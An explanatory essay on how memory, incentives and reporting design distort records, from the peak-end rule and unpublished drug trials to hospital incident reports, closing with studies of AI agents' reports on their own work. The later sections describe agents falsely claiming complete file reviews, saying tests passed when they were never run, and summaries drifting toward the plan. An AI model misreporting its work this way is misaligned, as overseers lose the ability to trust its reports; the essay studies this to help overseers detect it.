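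The peak-end rule may matter most for intense experiences. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* contrasts the classic experiments, which used cold water and invasive procedures, with research on ordinary days in three national samples. In that research, a time-weighted average best predicted how people judged a day, and people largely ignored how the day ended. It is hard to say whether an agent's night of failed attempts is more like the intense experiences or the ordinary days, because that depends on how much the agent's state varies.

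### How the question changes the answer

*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest daily-life test. Over four weeks, 1,889 people in Germany and Poland rated how happy they were several times a day, producing 131,575 sets of ratings. At the end, they all rated the statement "In general, I feel happy." Some also rated how happy they had felt over the past four weeks, while others estimated the average of the answers they had given. Where the study included both questions, each person received one at random.

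| Question after four weeks | People | Average alone | Average, peak and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy in general | 1,889 | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Happy over the past four weeks | 411 | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Average of earlier answers | 374 | 54.9% | 55.1% |

*Percentage of the variation between people's later answers that their momentary ratings explain, from Scharbert and colleagues. The peak is a person's happiest rating and the end is their last.*

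Both the peak and the end influenced answers to the general question, but the average rating had nearly four times the weight of either. When the question was about the past four weeks, only the last rating had a detectable effect, and that effect became uncertain once the researchers allowed for whether a person's happiness had been rising or falling. When people estimated the average of their earlier answers, neither the peak nor the end had a detectable effect.

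Scharbert and colleagues found larger effects when they used a person's happiest week and last week instead of single moments. This is partly a statistical artefact, as they acknowledge. One week's ratings make up about a quarter of the four-week average. The effect of single peaks was probably understated, because the happiest rating averaged 5.49 on a scale that stopped at 6, which left little room for peaks to differ between people.

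People also exaggerated their anxiety and stress less when they estimated the average of their earlier answers than when they recalled the past four weeks. Their recalled anxiety was 1.20 standard deviations higher than the average of their momentary ratings, but their estimates were only 0.67 higher. For stress, the gap fell from 1.13 to 0.46. People remembered being happier than they had reported at the time too, but that gap was almost the same for both questions.

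An overseer could apply this by asking an agent how much strain it recorded on average in its earlier entries, instead of how strained it was during the night. The agent would need to have made those entries and still be able to read them. If the entries are numerical ratings, software can calculate the average without asking the agent. The wording of the question matters more when the entries are in words, because someone still has to turn them into an overall judgement.

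### When beliefs replace memories

Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore proposed in 2002 that people draw on different kinds of knowledge to report their feelings as an experience gets further away. People can report a feeling directly while they have it. Soon afterwards, they have to infer how they felt from particular moments they recall, such as an argument at lunch. When a question covers a long period, those moments are harder to retrieve and combine, so people rely more on general beliefs about themselves, such as that they are anxious people.

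Barrett (1997), in *The Relationships Among Momentary Emotion Experiences, Personality Descriptions, and Retrospective Ratings*, found evidence of this shift. Students completed a personality questionnaire, rated their emotions three times a day for 90 days, and then rated how they had felt overall. Their recall contained a good deal of accurate information. Among the 52 who finished, average momentary ratings correlated with recalled ratings at 0.63 for negative emotion and 0.76 for positive emotion.

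But students who had described themselves as neurotic, meaning prone to anxiety, anger and low mood, remembered more negative emotion than they had reported at the time. Those who described themselves as extraverted tended to remember more positive emotion, though this result was weaker. In Barrett's data, the peak, measured as the most intense tenth of a student's ratings, predicted recalled negative emotion about as well as the average did, with a correlation of 0.64. The average for the final day had a correlation of only 0.36.

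Robinson and Clore's account does less well at predicting when peaks and endings matter. It suggests they should matter most when a question makes people recall specific moments, and least when it asks what people are like in general. Scharbert and colleagues found the reverse for single moments. They suggest that people's beliefs about themselves may draw heavily on their best and most recent experiences, which would explain the result but needs a separate test.

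A long recall period can also change what people think a question means. Stone and colleagues describe research in which people asked about their anger over the past year thought of rare, intense episodes, while those asked about the past week thought of milder, everyday ones. A person who mentions only the worst quarrel of the year may remember the smaller ones but assume the question was about serious anger. An agent asked about its month might likewise report one disastrous night and leave out twenty mildly frustrating ones.

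The way some agents' memory files are designed could cause the shift from episodes to beliefs. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* keeps its lessons in full but only a line about each event. If it had to describe its state over several weeks, it would have much more to say about what it is usually like than about what happened on a particular night. It could then treat a lesson such as "I rush when tests fail" as evidence of rushing, even if it wrote the lesson after a single incident.

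### An experiment with endings

A small experiment tested how endings affect the judgements of Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from 2024. The experimenter started with three conversations in which a user asked the model to condense some meeting notes and then scolded it for eight turns. The user belittled the model's ability in one conversation, insulted it in another, and compared it unfavourably with other models in the third. The experimenter then gave each conversation six different four-turn endings, ranging from apology and praise to more scolding.

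After every turn, the model rated how it was doing from 1 (as bad as it gets) to 7 (as good as it gets). Later it read two complete transcripts and chose which of the "experiences" had been better to go through. The experimenter asked about each pair twice, swapping the transcripts' labels, and counted the answer only if the model chose the same transcript both times.

The last four turns strongly affected which version the model preferred. Each ending's preference score is the average probability that the model chose that version in its usable comparisons. The score was 0.999 for apology and praise and 0.082 for continued scolding. For Llama-3.3-70B, a newer version tested on its own set of conversations, the scores were 1.000 and 0.031.

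These scores alone do not show that the model gives endings special weight, because replacing four turns of insults with praise improves the whole conversation, and a model that weighed every turn equally would also prefer the version with praise. A more informative comparison used the same turns in a different order, with the praise earlier and the scolding at the end. In two of the three conversations, the reordered version had the higher total of turn-by-turn ratings, but the model preferred the version that ended in praise. In one of these two, the reordered version totaled 52.8 and the version that ended in praise totaled 48.4, and the model chose the latter with a probability of 1.00.

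The final rating didn't reliably predict the choice either. The experimenter compared the original nine-turn conversations with longer versions that ended in four turns of sharp complaints about the model's work. In the conversation that belittled the model's ability, the longer version had the lower final rating, 1.29 against 1.85, but the model chose it with a probability of 0.82. In the conversation with insults, the longer version had the higher final rating, and the model chose that version too. The third comparison was unusable because the model's answer changed when the labels changed.

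The model's preference for the longer version resembles the cold-water result because it chose more unpleasant turns over fewer. But the students had rated the ending of the trial they chose as milder, whereas the model had rated the ending as worse in the first of these conversations. Its ratings may also be poor measures of its state, as Martorell and Bianchi found for smaller models, so it is unclear from the mismatch whether the ratings or the later choice is closer to the truth.

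In another part of the experiment, the experimenter varied the user's last messages and the model's last replies separately, and had three other models judge the same transcripts. These replies ranged from delivering the requested summary to admitting failure or not responding.

| Model judging | Effect of the last replies | Effect of the user's last messages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.23 | 0.92 |
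| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.73 | 0.15 |

*Difference between the highest and lowest average win rates when only that part of the ending changed.*

The Llama models responded mainly to how the user treated the model, and the other two mainly to what the model had done. If this carries over to agents' reports, a company's agent summaries could change after it switches models because the new model responds to a different part of the ending.

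The other models had not taken part in the conversations, but they chose the same transcript as Llama-3.1-70B in 122 of the 131 comparisons where both they and Llama gave a stable answer. Llama's choice may therefore reflect how the transcripts read more than anything it went through. The doctors and nurses in the colonoscopy study also judged an experience that was not their own, although they had been in the room.

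The experiment used one task and three sets of scolding, and most of its results come from one older model. Only 55 of the 84 main comparisons were usable. The results show that endings can strongly affect a model's choice, but they do not establish a peak-end rule. Establishing one would require varying the worst moment while keeping the ending the same, and testing whether the peak and end predict the choice better than an average does. Even in the reordered conversations, the model might have preferred the improvement over time rather than the ending itself, since a version that ends in praise has both.

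### What an agent can reread

People have to reconstruct a day from memory. When researchers asked people each evening what they had been doing at every hour, the answers matched reports made during the day for nearly 75 per cent of activities. They placed another 13 per cent at the wrong time and seem to have made up 10 per cent. An agent whose whole night of work still fits in its context window can reread every attempt, and could in principle count the failures before describing them.

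An agent with access to the full text may still write an unbalanced summary. It might reread forty failed attempts and one success and write that the night went well. Llama-3.1-70B had both transcripts in its context when it made its choices, so forgetting can't explain the effect of the endings. Kahneman and colleagues likewise attribute duration neglect to attention rather than lost information.

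During a long task, the agent's context window may fill up several times. Each time, software commonly replaces the older part of the conversation with a shorter summary. An account the agent writes afterwards could therefore overemphasize the end of the task, even if the agent gave equal weight to everything it could still read.

Suppose a night is divided into four equal stretches, and the agent says ten times in each that it is stuck. At the end of each of the first three stretches, the software shortens the whole record so far and keeps half of these remarks. By morning, it has shortened the record of the first stretch three times and hasn't shortened that of the last.

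| Stretch | Remarks made | Shortenings | Remarks left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 3 | 1.25 |
| Second | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Third | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The last quarter of the night would supply 10 of the 18.75 remaining remarks, or 53 per cent, although the agent was stuck equally often throughout. If the last stretch had been calm, only 8.75 of the 30 remarks would remain, and the agent would summarise the night from a record that made it look much easier than it was.

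In practice, a summary is unlikely to keep a random selection of the agent's remarks. If its purpose is to let the agent continue working, it will tend to keep what the agent needs next and omit a crisis that the agent has already resolved. The summary could then leave out the worst moment of the run, although in people the worst moment is among those that influence memory most. The summary may also reflect what the agent planned more than what it did.

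Shortening can also remove information about duration. Forty failed attempts may become "tried several fixes", and the agent can no longer recover the number from its context. The execution log still records the attempts, so an overseer can add their number and timing to the agent's account. But the log cannot restore the agent's remarks about its own state unless the software also saved the original text.

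A developer could separate the effects of shortening from those of judgement by running two copies of an agent from the end of the same task, one with the full transcript and one with the shortened context. Both would answer the same question about the night. Consistent differences across many pairs would come from the shortening. If the copies with full transcripts still described a night more favourably when the same difficulties came early than when they came late, the cause would be how the model weighs what it reads, and a larger context window would not fix it.

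## Unfavourable results left out of clinical trials and incident reports

Memory or a vague instruction can produce a misleading record even when nobody wants one. But people who report on their own work often have a stake in the record, such as a drug they hope to sell or a mistake they would rather not explain. Their omissions are hard to study because usually only they know what they left out. In a few cases, researchers have found a second record of what happened that the reporter did not control.

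### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to use in its application. It must also state beforehand how it will analyse each trial, and later hand over the results with the raw data. It therefore can't drop a failed trial from the FDA's files or switch to a measure that makes the drug look better. These requirements did not apply to the journals that doctors read.

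Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials with the journal articles on those trials. They got some of the reviews from the agency's website and the rest from colleagues who had obtained paper copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The reviews covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then looked for a journal article on each trial. If they found none, they asked the manufacturer, eventually by certified letter.

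| FDA's verdict | Trials | Article agrees with FDA | Article presents trial as positive, against FDA's verdict | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 articles, 48 (94 per cent) reported positive results, whereas the FDA counted 51 per cent of the trials as positive.

The drugs also looked more effective in the journals. The average difference between drug and placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher. Leaving out the unpublished trials accounted for 0.06 of the gap, since the FDA's own figures for the published trials average 0.37. The other 0.04 came from how companies and researchers wrote up the published trials. Nine of the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA omitted the result for the main outcome chosen in advance, and the other two played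 it down.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held the trials back or journals had rejected them. Publication bias may also be unusually severe for antidepressants. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* made the same comparison for drugs that treat schizophrenia. Four of the 24 trials, all with disappointing results, were missing from the journals. But the average effect in the journals was only slightly higher than in the FDA's files, and the difference could have been due to chance.

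### Outcomes that disappeared between plan and paper

Most trials measure many outcomes, so a published article can report some and leave out others. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) compared the plans for 102 trials with the resulting articles, covering 3,736 outcomes in all. They had unrestricted access to the trial plans that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg approved in 1994 and 1995.

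In the median trial, the articles reported half of the efficacy outcomes and 65 per cent of the harm outcomes in too little detail for other researchers to reuse. For efficacy, statistically significant outcomes had 2.4 times the odds of being fully reported. That would be the case, for example, if 71 per cent of significant outcomes and 50 per cent of the others were fully reported. For harm, the odds ratio was 4.7.

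A significant difference in side effects was more likely to be reported in full than an insignificant one, which doesn't fit a simple account of researchers hiding unfavourable results. Chan and colleagues did not separate differences that favoured the new treatment from those that counted against it, so the total could include some concealment. But the outcomes most at risk of incomplete reporting seem to have been those that showed no significant difference.

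Of the 82 trials with a defined primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked, 51 (62 per cent) had added, dropped or demoted one by the time of publication, and none of the articles acknowledged the change. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* gives a range of 40 to 62 per cent for such studies. The changes favoured significant findings in 16 trials and non-significant ones in 14, and in the remaining 21 the direction was mixed or unclear.

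Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left anything out. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, and the documents showed that all 42 were wrong. Some had probably forgotten, years after the trial. Chan and colleagues then sent the researchers a list of the omissions they had found, and none of the researchers added to it. An overseer should therefore put little weight on a reporter's assurance that a record is complete.

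### Experiments nobody wrote up

Turner and colleagues could not tell at what stage the missing trials were dropped, but Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits could for a set of survey experiments (*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, 2014). They used the online archive of TESS, a US programme that runs experiments for social scientists on representative samples of Americans. The archive lists experiments regardless of their results. Franco and colleagues searched for papers from the experiments of 2002 to 2012 and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 for which they found none.

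| Result | Experiments | Never written up | Written up but unpublished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses mostly supported | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 |
| Hypotheses mostly unsupported | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 |

Researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of the unsupportive ("null") results, compared with 4 per cent of the strong ones. Among the experiments they did write up, null results were published about as often (10 of 17) as strong ones (56 of 87). Most of the unpublished null results had never been written up, so no journal editor had seen them. The 17 papers are a small sample, though, and may have reported the most interesting null results, so journals could still be biased against the rest.

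Twenty-six researchers explained why they had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought a null result had no chance of publication, even if they found it interesting, and nine had turned to other projects. Two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. These researchers had guessed what readers would want, without being told to suppress anything. An agent instructed to capture what matters has to make a similar guess.

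### Harm that hospital staff did not report

Most US hospitals ask staff to file a report when care harms a patient. Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, used the records of 795 patients from three hospitals to check how much of this harm staff report. Trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", which are possible signs of harm such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result. They investigated each trigger, and a doctor had to confirm their findings.

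The reviewers found 354 cases of harm, while staff had reported four. At one of the hospitals, a separate team checked both methods by reviewing the complete records of the same patients. The trigger search had identified 95 per cent of the patients whom this team found to have been harmed, and voluntary reports had identified none. All three hospitals had well-established safety programmes, so a lack of interest in safety is unlikely to explain the gap. The true gap may be larger, because the reviewers could find only harm that had left evidence in the records.

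A more recent audit, by the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers many more hospitals. HHS OIG had identified 299 cases of harm among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, all covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. For *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), it asked the hospitals whether their own safety systems had recorded each case. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered about 266 cases. They had missed 49 per cent of these cases and captured 35 per cent (94 cases), and their answers about the rest were unclear.

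In 2012, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* put the share captured at 14 per cent. That figure covered only incident reports, while the later figure of 35 per cent covered every kind of surveillance, so the rise doesn't show that staff became more forthcoming. Hospitals most often found the 94 cases by reviewing records or monitoring patients in real time.

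Staff said that in 46 per cent of the missed cases they had not considered the event to be harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. They were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. A narrow definition can also suit a hospital that wants a clean record, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether events were missed because staff did not see them as harm or because the hospital was protecting itself.

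It is more natural to suspect self-interest in nursing homes, whose own reports of falls feed into public quality ratings. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) covers falls that put Medicare-enrolled residents in hospital, which are hard to mistake for trivial events. HHS OIG notes that providers may have a disincentive to report falls, which lower their ratings.

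### Why NASA collects reports it cannot count

Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers in the United States can report safety problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but NASA receives the reports and removes names and other identifying details. According to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, the FAA asked NASA to do this because NASA had no power to enforce rules. AVweb's *NASA Forms* explains that someone who broke a rule also avoids a fine or a suspended licence if the violation was inadvertent and not criminal, and they reported the problem within ten days.

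NASA warns that the number of reports cannot show how common a problem is. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody knows what share of events gets reported or whether that share changes over time. A rise in reports of pilots lining up with the wrong runway might only mean that a magazine article had reminded pilots to file. The protection from penalties also affects which events get reported, because it gives a pilot who strayed into restricted airspace a personal reason to file. A pilot who found a chart confusing but broke no rule would file only out of public spirit. An analyst who treated the reports as a fair sample would probably overestimate how often safety problems involve broken rules.

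NASA does not verify the reports either, but its *ASRS Database Online* describes the narratives as "an exceptionally rich source of information" for research and training. A crew's account can explain how two competent people misread the same instruction, which a count of reports could not, and a single report can be enough to warn others of a hazard. Researchers have used the reports to study fatigue and how crews work together, according to slides by NASA (2021). In the 2012 audit, hospital administrators told HHS OIG that incident reports were an incomplete guide to how often harm occurred, but they kept relying on them because they valued the staff's accounts.

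### When a reader can treat silence as bad news

A reader who suspects a motive to hide bad results can try to guard against it by assuming the worst about anyone who says nothing. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that under certain conditions this scepticism leads to full disclosure.

Suppose a company tests a drug and scores it from 1 to 5, with each score equally likely. The company can publish the score or keep quiet, but it can't publish a false one, and it wants doctors to think as well of the drug as possible. If doctors took silence to mean the average score, 3, a company with a 4 or 5 would publish. Silence would then mean a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a company with a 3 would publish too. The remaining scores, 1 and 2, average 1.5, so a company with a 2 would also publish. Only a company with a 1 would have nothing to gain by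 publishing, so doctors can read silence as a 1.

The argument requires doctors to know that the company has a score. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens if they don't. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company never completed a test, and that it has no way to prove this. Each score then has a 10 per cent chance. If companies hide scores of 1 and 2, a silent company is either one of those or one with no result, whose drug is average as far as anyone knows. The doctors' best estimate is

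(0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7 ≈ 2.57

A company with a result of 2 gains by staying silent and a company with a result of 3 gains by publishing, so no company has a reason to change what it does. The bad results stay hidden because outsiders can't tell the companies withholding them from those that had nothing to publish.

| Chance that the company has no result | Scores it gains by hiding | Doctors' estimate after silence |
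|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.71 |
| 50% | 1 and 2 | 2.57 |

Doctors in this model judge drugs correctly on average, because they lower their rating of every silent company's drug. Part of the harm falls on companies that really have no result, whose drugs doctors rate at 2.57 instead of 3. Real readers may judge less accurately than the model's doctors. To discount the antidepressant literature correctly, a doctor would have needed some idea of how many trials were missing, and nothing in the journals indicated this.

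In the model, publishing also takes no time or effort. The researchers in Franco and colleagues' study faced weeks of writing a paper they expected journals to reject, which can keep people from publishing even when they have nothing to hide.

A log in which an agent chooses what to report about itself fits Dye's version better than the original. The agent often has no strain to report, so an overseer who took every hour without an entry as a sign of a hidden crisis would usually be wrong. The overseer can do better by reducing the number of innocent explanations for a missing entry, as the lower rows of the table suggest.

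### Registration

Registering a trial in advance puts its existence on a public list, so a company can no longer let doctors assume it had nothing to publish. In 2004 an international group of medical journal editors announced that they would publish a trial's results only if the trial had been registered before it began, and a 2007 US law made registration compulsory for many trials.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the 2008 comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 others, seven (47 per cent) were published as unsuccessful. The figure for the older drugs was 11 per cent, counted slightly differently than in 2008. Published results overstated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations,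 down from 0.10 for the older drugs.

In the paper's list of trials, six of the eight unsuccessful trials with a registry number appeared openly, compared with one of the seven without a number. The other two trials with a number appeared only in a combined article, which accounted for dropouts differently and reported a positive result. The other six without a number never appeared. Five of those six tested the same drug, vilazodone, so one company's habits could explain much of the difference. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have improved reporting without any new rules.

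Registration has been less effective where nobody enforces it. NEJM Clinician describes a study of 323 trials published in 2008, after the editors' rule took effect. Researchers had not registered 28 per cent of them, had registered 14 per cent only after the trial ended, and had left important details out of the registrations for another 12 per cent. By 2022, the US government had failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law. *Comparison of primary endpoints between publications, registries, and protocols* notes that even when trials are registered, articles still often report a different main outcome from the one in the registry.

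TESS had a list of every survey experiment, yet researchers still did not write up most of the null results. The list made it possible to measure how many results were missing but did not prevent the omissions. Journals that offer a format called Registered Reports decide whether to accept a study before anyone knows the results, so researchers have much less reason to abandon a null result. More than 300 journals offered the format by late 2021, though few of the major medical journals did.

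### Protection and outside audit

The evidence that protecting reporters makes a record more complete is weaker than the aviation system's reputation might suggest. Many people are evidently willing to describe their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them, since the system received an average of about 2,850 reports a month in the years after 1988. But without a count of the events they didn't report, the share they report could be high or low. Protection also can't help when people don't regard an event as reportable, which was the most common reason for the gaps in hospitals.

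A legal duty to report helped only somewhat. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, a companion to the 2025 audit, reports that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 cases they had captured. Hospitals reported five of those 15 (a third) and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79 (about a tenth). These numbers are small, and the cases that the rules covered may have differed in other ways.

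Audits against a second record did the most to reveal omissions, because they work whether the reporter hid something, forgot it or never thought it worth mentioning. But these audits do not ensure that anyone acts on the findings. Of 48 captured cases for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. HHS agencies had not carried out any of the audit's recommendations as of HHS OIG's last status update, and HHS OIG closed one unimplemented in November 2025.

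An audit also needs a separate record to check reports against. A reviewer can discover an unreported overdose because a nurse recorded the antidote for reasons unrelated to incident reporting. An agent's strain may leave no such trace in the execution log.

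## What agents leave out of reports on their own work

An execution log shows which files an agent opened and which commands it ran, though it may hold no trace of the agent's strain. Researchers have used such logs to check agents' reports on their work. Their studies test claims such as "all tests pass", not entries about strain or confidence. An agent that doesn't report that it left files unread might also leave strain out of its self-log, but these studies can't show whether it would.

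### How much of the work a report mentions

When a coding agent finishes a task, it usually sends the developer a short closing message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these messages with the execution logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They split each message into claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. In the 5,115 sessions they could compare, the average message mentioned 9.4 per cent of the agent's actions.

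They also gave each message to a language model and asked it to list the implied actions by type, such as reading a file or running a command. They scored each list against the log from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and invented actions. The average score was 0.20, so a reader with only the message could recover roughly a fifth of the log.

The messages' brevity alone explains much of this. The median session contained 59 actions and the median message made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, four accurate claims would cover at most 6.8 per cent of the log. The median message covered 5.1 per cent. Brevity limits scores on the other measure too. A list of four correct actions would score about 0.13 against a log of 59, and the median score was 0.14. These comparisons are rough, but they suggest that the typical message was about as informative on these measures as its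 length allowed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a message naming every action would be as long as the log, and few developers would want to read it.

Messages left out only slightly more when the work went badly, which gives an overseer less reason to worry. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed some of the agent's code, the messages omitted 1.6 percentage points more of the log than in other sessions. Developers change code for many reasons, so this is an imperfect sign of trouble, but an unusually thin message was evidently a weak warning. Only about 5 per cent of claims were about something the agent had not done. Another 32 per cent were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug, which a list of actions often can't confirm.

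Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false, but this part of the study failed. They used a language model to judge whether the log supported a claim when simple text matching could not settle it. To check the model, they judged 99 of these claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 67 per cent of them, but the hand check accepted only 36 per cent. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3 per cent unsupported claims, but they regard it as a lower bound because the model accepted too many claims.

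The hand check did find some clear cases. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported creating a pull request, a proposal to add code to a project, but its log contained no command that would have created one.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could recover both a plan and a log, agents abandoned an average of 28 per cent of the planned steps. The researchers then asked whether the closing message was closer to what the agent had planned or to what it had done. They reduced all three records to sequences of six types of action and calculated

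drift towards the plan = share of the message's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

where the steps have to appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. The plan contains the message's whole sequence and the log contains two thirds of it, so the score is about 0.33.

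The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, so messages were not generally closer to the plan than to the log. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical message was closer to the plan.

Part of this pattern follows from how the score is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains every planned step, so the message can't share more with the plan than with the log, and the score is zero or below whatever the agent writes. This would produce some correlation even if agents paid no attention to their plans when writing their messages. But the calculation doesn't force scores above zero in the other sessions, and the relationship barely changed when the researchers allowed for the lengths of the three sequences. The drift is probably real, though a correlation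 of 0.55 may overstate it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say why the drift occurs. Training might favour a coherent story, or an agent might use its plan as an outline for the summary. The plan and the message may also look alike because both describe the work in broad steps, whereas the log records every small step. An overseer most needs the log when the agent has changed course, because that is when the message is least likely to match what the agent did.

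### Reviews that skipped files

An agent's closing message can leave out most of the log and still contain everything the developer needs, so a fairer test is whether it leaves out a fact that matters. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tests whether an agent admits that it did not open every file it was supposed to review.

Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks. The agent turns a software team's backlog into a planning brief, checks a collection of mathematical proofs, or reviews code for security, infrastructure problems or readiness for release. Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. All the files for a task fit in each model's context window, so no agent had to skip any. The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped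 its review. This made the report a prompted entry, in the terms used for self-logs, so the agent did not have to think of writing one itself.

The researchers set a generous standard for a complete review, counting a file as opened if the agent received even one line found only in that file. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4 per cent of those incomplete reviews, the report was misleading because it either falsely claimed that the agent had read everything or did not mention the gap.

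| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Silent about it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
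| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 4% | 40% | 56% |

*How each model reported its incomplete reviews, from Smyth and colleagues. Rows may not add up to 100 because of rounding.*

The models differed more in how they misled than in how often. Claude Opus 5 always either admitted a gap or denied it. Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. An overseer who checked reports only for false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest of the twelve models, although its reports were misleading more often than those of Claude Opus 5 and both GLM models.

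Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so small slips don't explain the false claims. More capable models within the Claude and GPT families were no more honest about their incomplete reviews.

To test whether gaps in review mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task's files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32.4 per cent of the defects. Those that didn't mention a gap missed 42.0 per cent, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2 per cent. Agents reported 83.2 per cent of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8 per cent when they had not, so the skipped reading, rather than the false claim itself, accounts for most of the difference.

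Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 per cent, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof review, where defects were harder to find. An honest report was still useful because the reader knew to keep looking, whereas a false one gave them good reason to stop.

Using subagents, additional agents that the main one can start and direct, made reviews more complete but did not make the reports more reliable. Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents in 1,200 further runs with six models. More reviews covered every file when subagents were used. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, its report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For the Claude models, this rate was higher than without subagents. A main agent that receives only its subagents' summaries may not know what they skipped when it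 writes the final report.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these percentages do not estimate how often agents mislead people in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the reports into the categories in the table, though it had a list of the files each agent had and had not opened.

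### How a real action becomes an overstated result

False reporting is less common in ordinary work, but its rate is still substantial. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat with records of the work that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2 per cent) and more than one in 100 of those.

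To learn how such claims arise, they studied another 339 that the agent admitted were wrong after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. Less often, it had misdescribed a count, an action or a test result, credited evidence to the wrong file or version, or given a faulty technical explanation. The collection contains only errors that a user noticed, so the proportions could differ among unnoticed errors.

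Agents seldom invented the work they reported. In one case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested whether it would start. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, but it used a stand-in for the program that the plugin had to connect to. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, and the user's next attempt hung. The agent had done the rebuild and the test, but it left out the stand-in and so presented a result about one part as a result about the whole. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have said that the test passed with the stand-in and that startup in the real program still had to be checked.

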